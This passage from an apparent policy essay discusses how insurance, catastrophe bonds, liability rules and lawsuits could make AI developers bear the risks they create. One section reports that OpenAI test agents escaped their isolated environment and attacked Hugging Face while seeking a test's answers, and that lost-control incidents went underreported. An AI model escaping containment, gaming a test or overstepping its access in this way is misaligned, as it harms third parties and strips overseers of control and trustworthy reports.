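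With $2 billion of cover against a $200 billion harm, the safeguard in the earlier example would reduce the premium by only about $10 million a year. The main benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover. To strengthen the financial incentive, Trout also suggests that governments charge risk-based premiums for disasters that nobody can insure commercially. Such a premium is effectively a tax, and it works even if the government could never pay for the disaster, because the developer pays before anything goes wrong.

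A shared pool like the American nuclear industry's could provide more compensation than private insurance. If five developers each pledged $10 billion, victims could claim up to $50 billion. But five companies would spread risk much less well than the owners of 95 reactors do, and a disaster that made investors abandon AI could bankrupt several of them at once. Each developer's contribution should depend on how widely its models are used and how capable they are. If all contributed equally, the others would cover most of the risk added by one company's expansion.

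Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead. A developer might sell a $1 billion bond that pays extra interest. If a specified disaster happens, investors lose their money and it goes to the victims. Alphabet used such bonds in 2020 to cover earthquake risk. If investors accept 3 percentage points of extra interest, they presumably think the yearly chance of losing everything is below 3 percent, which gives the public an estimate of the risk from outside the developer.

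These bonds usually last several years, so the interest would have to rise with the model's use. Otherwise the developer could expand use and leave investors with more risk for the same interest. The contract would also have to define the disaster precisely, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Investors wouldn't inspect the developer as a specialized insurer would. Bonds are therefore better as extra money behind an insurer than as a replacement for one.

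### Insurance and law in 2026

Many insurers are moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal".

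Excluding AI losses from insurance can discourage offsetting, because uninsured businesses have to pay for their AI's mistakes themselves. But the exclusion applies to careful and careless businesses alike, and a small company may be unable to compensate the people it harms. Some insurers now sell separate AI policies. In 2025, for example, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such policies could reward safer use if safer businesses paid lower premiums, but they provide far too little cover for a catastrophe.

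Insurance probably won't work without liability, according to comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which were published by the Institute for Law & AI but not written on its behalf. A developer has little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring. California's SB 53 doesn't provide that liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts it with the bill that the governor vetoed a year earlier, which focused on making companies liable for harm.

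Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers over defective products. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI, if the developers publish certain information about their models. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

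Shielding developers from liability in return for compliance would make offsetting worse. A developer could meet the required standard, then expand without paying for the harm that remained. It would also have little reason to adopt safeguards the standard didn't mention. Amodei argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield companies from liability, and that society needs both regulation and liability.

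Amodei wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care. This is better than shielding companies that meet an official standard from liability, because a court could still find that the standard was too low. But a careful developer could expand without paying for the harm it still causes others, so this rule would need to be combined with strict liability for the gravest harms or a limit on total risk.

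### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing a different legal route by suing OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had gained access to five customer datasets.

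California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them out of some experiments, and that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

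OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson said the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on a claim for a victim's losses. (Florida's June 2026 suit, over other harms, includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.) California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from any violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted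 each of 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately.

Taking away profits would do more to discourage offsetting, because the developer couldn't keep what it earned from the extra risk. The case also concerns experiments inside a company, which rules on product releases may not cover. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to count internal use as exposure.

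### Where liability fails

Victims often can't prove what caused their harm. Suppose a type of cyberattack succeeds 10 percent of the time without a model's help and 15 percent with it. The model accounts for a third of the successful attacks, but a victim usually has to prove that the model more likely than not caused the attack on them, so every victim could lose and the developer would pay nothing. If the model raised the success rate to 25 percent, it would account for 60 percent of the successful attacks, and every victim could recover their full losses. The developer would have a better incentive if it had to pay a third of the losses in the first case and 60 percent in the second.

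A new European product liability directive makes it easier for some victims to prove their claims. It is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, including software, and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. But it wouldn't help victims of models that their developer never put on the market, such as the experimental ones that attacked Hugging Face.

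Courts are also slow. If a developer discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a $1 billion judgment eight years from now matters to it about as much as paying $470 million today. The managers who approved the release may have left by then, and the company may no longer exist. Asbestos insurers faced ruinous claims decades after they collected their premiums. A regulator could reduce this problem by making developers set money aside immediately after a serious incident, before a court decides who was at fault.

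Nobody can sue after a disaster that kills everyone. Weil's punitive damages get around this problem only if smaller accidents happen first, and in a post for the Institute for Law & AI he accepts that liability doesn't work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give such warnings. He also points out that a company that pushes its rivals to move faster can't reasonably be held liable for the harm those rivals cause. For these risks, a developer has to pay before any harm occurs, through a government premium that rises with exposure, or face a limit that it can't pay to exceed.
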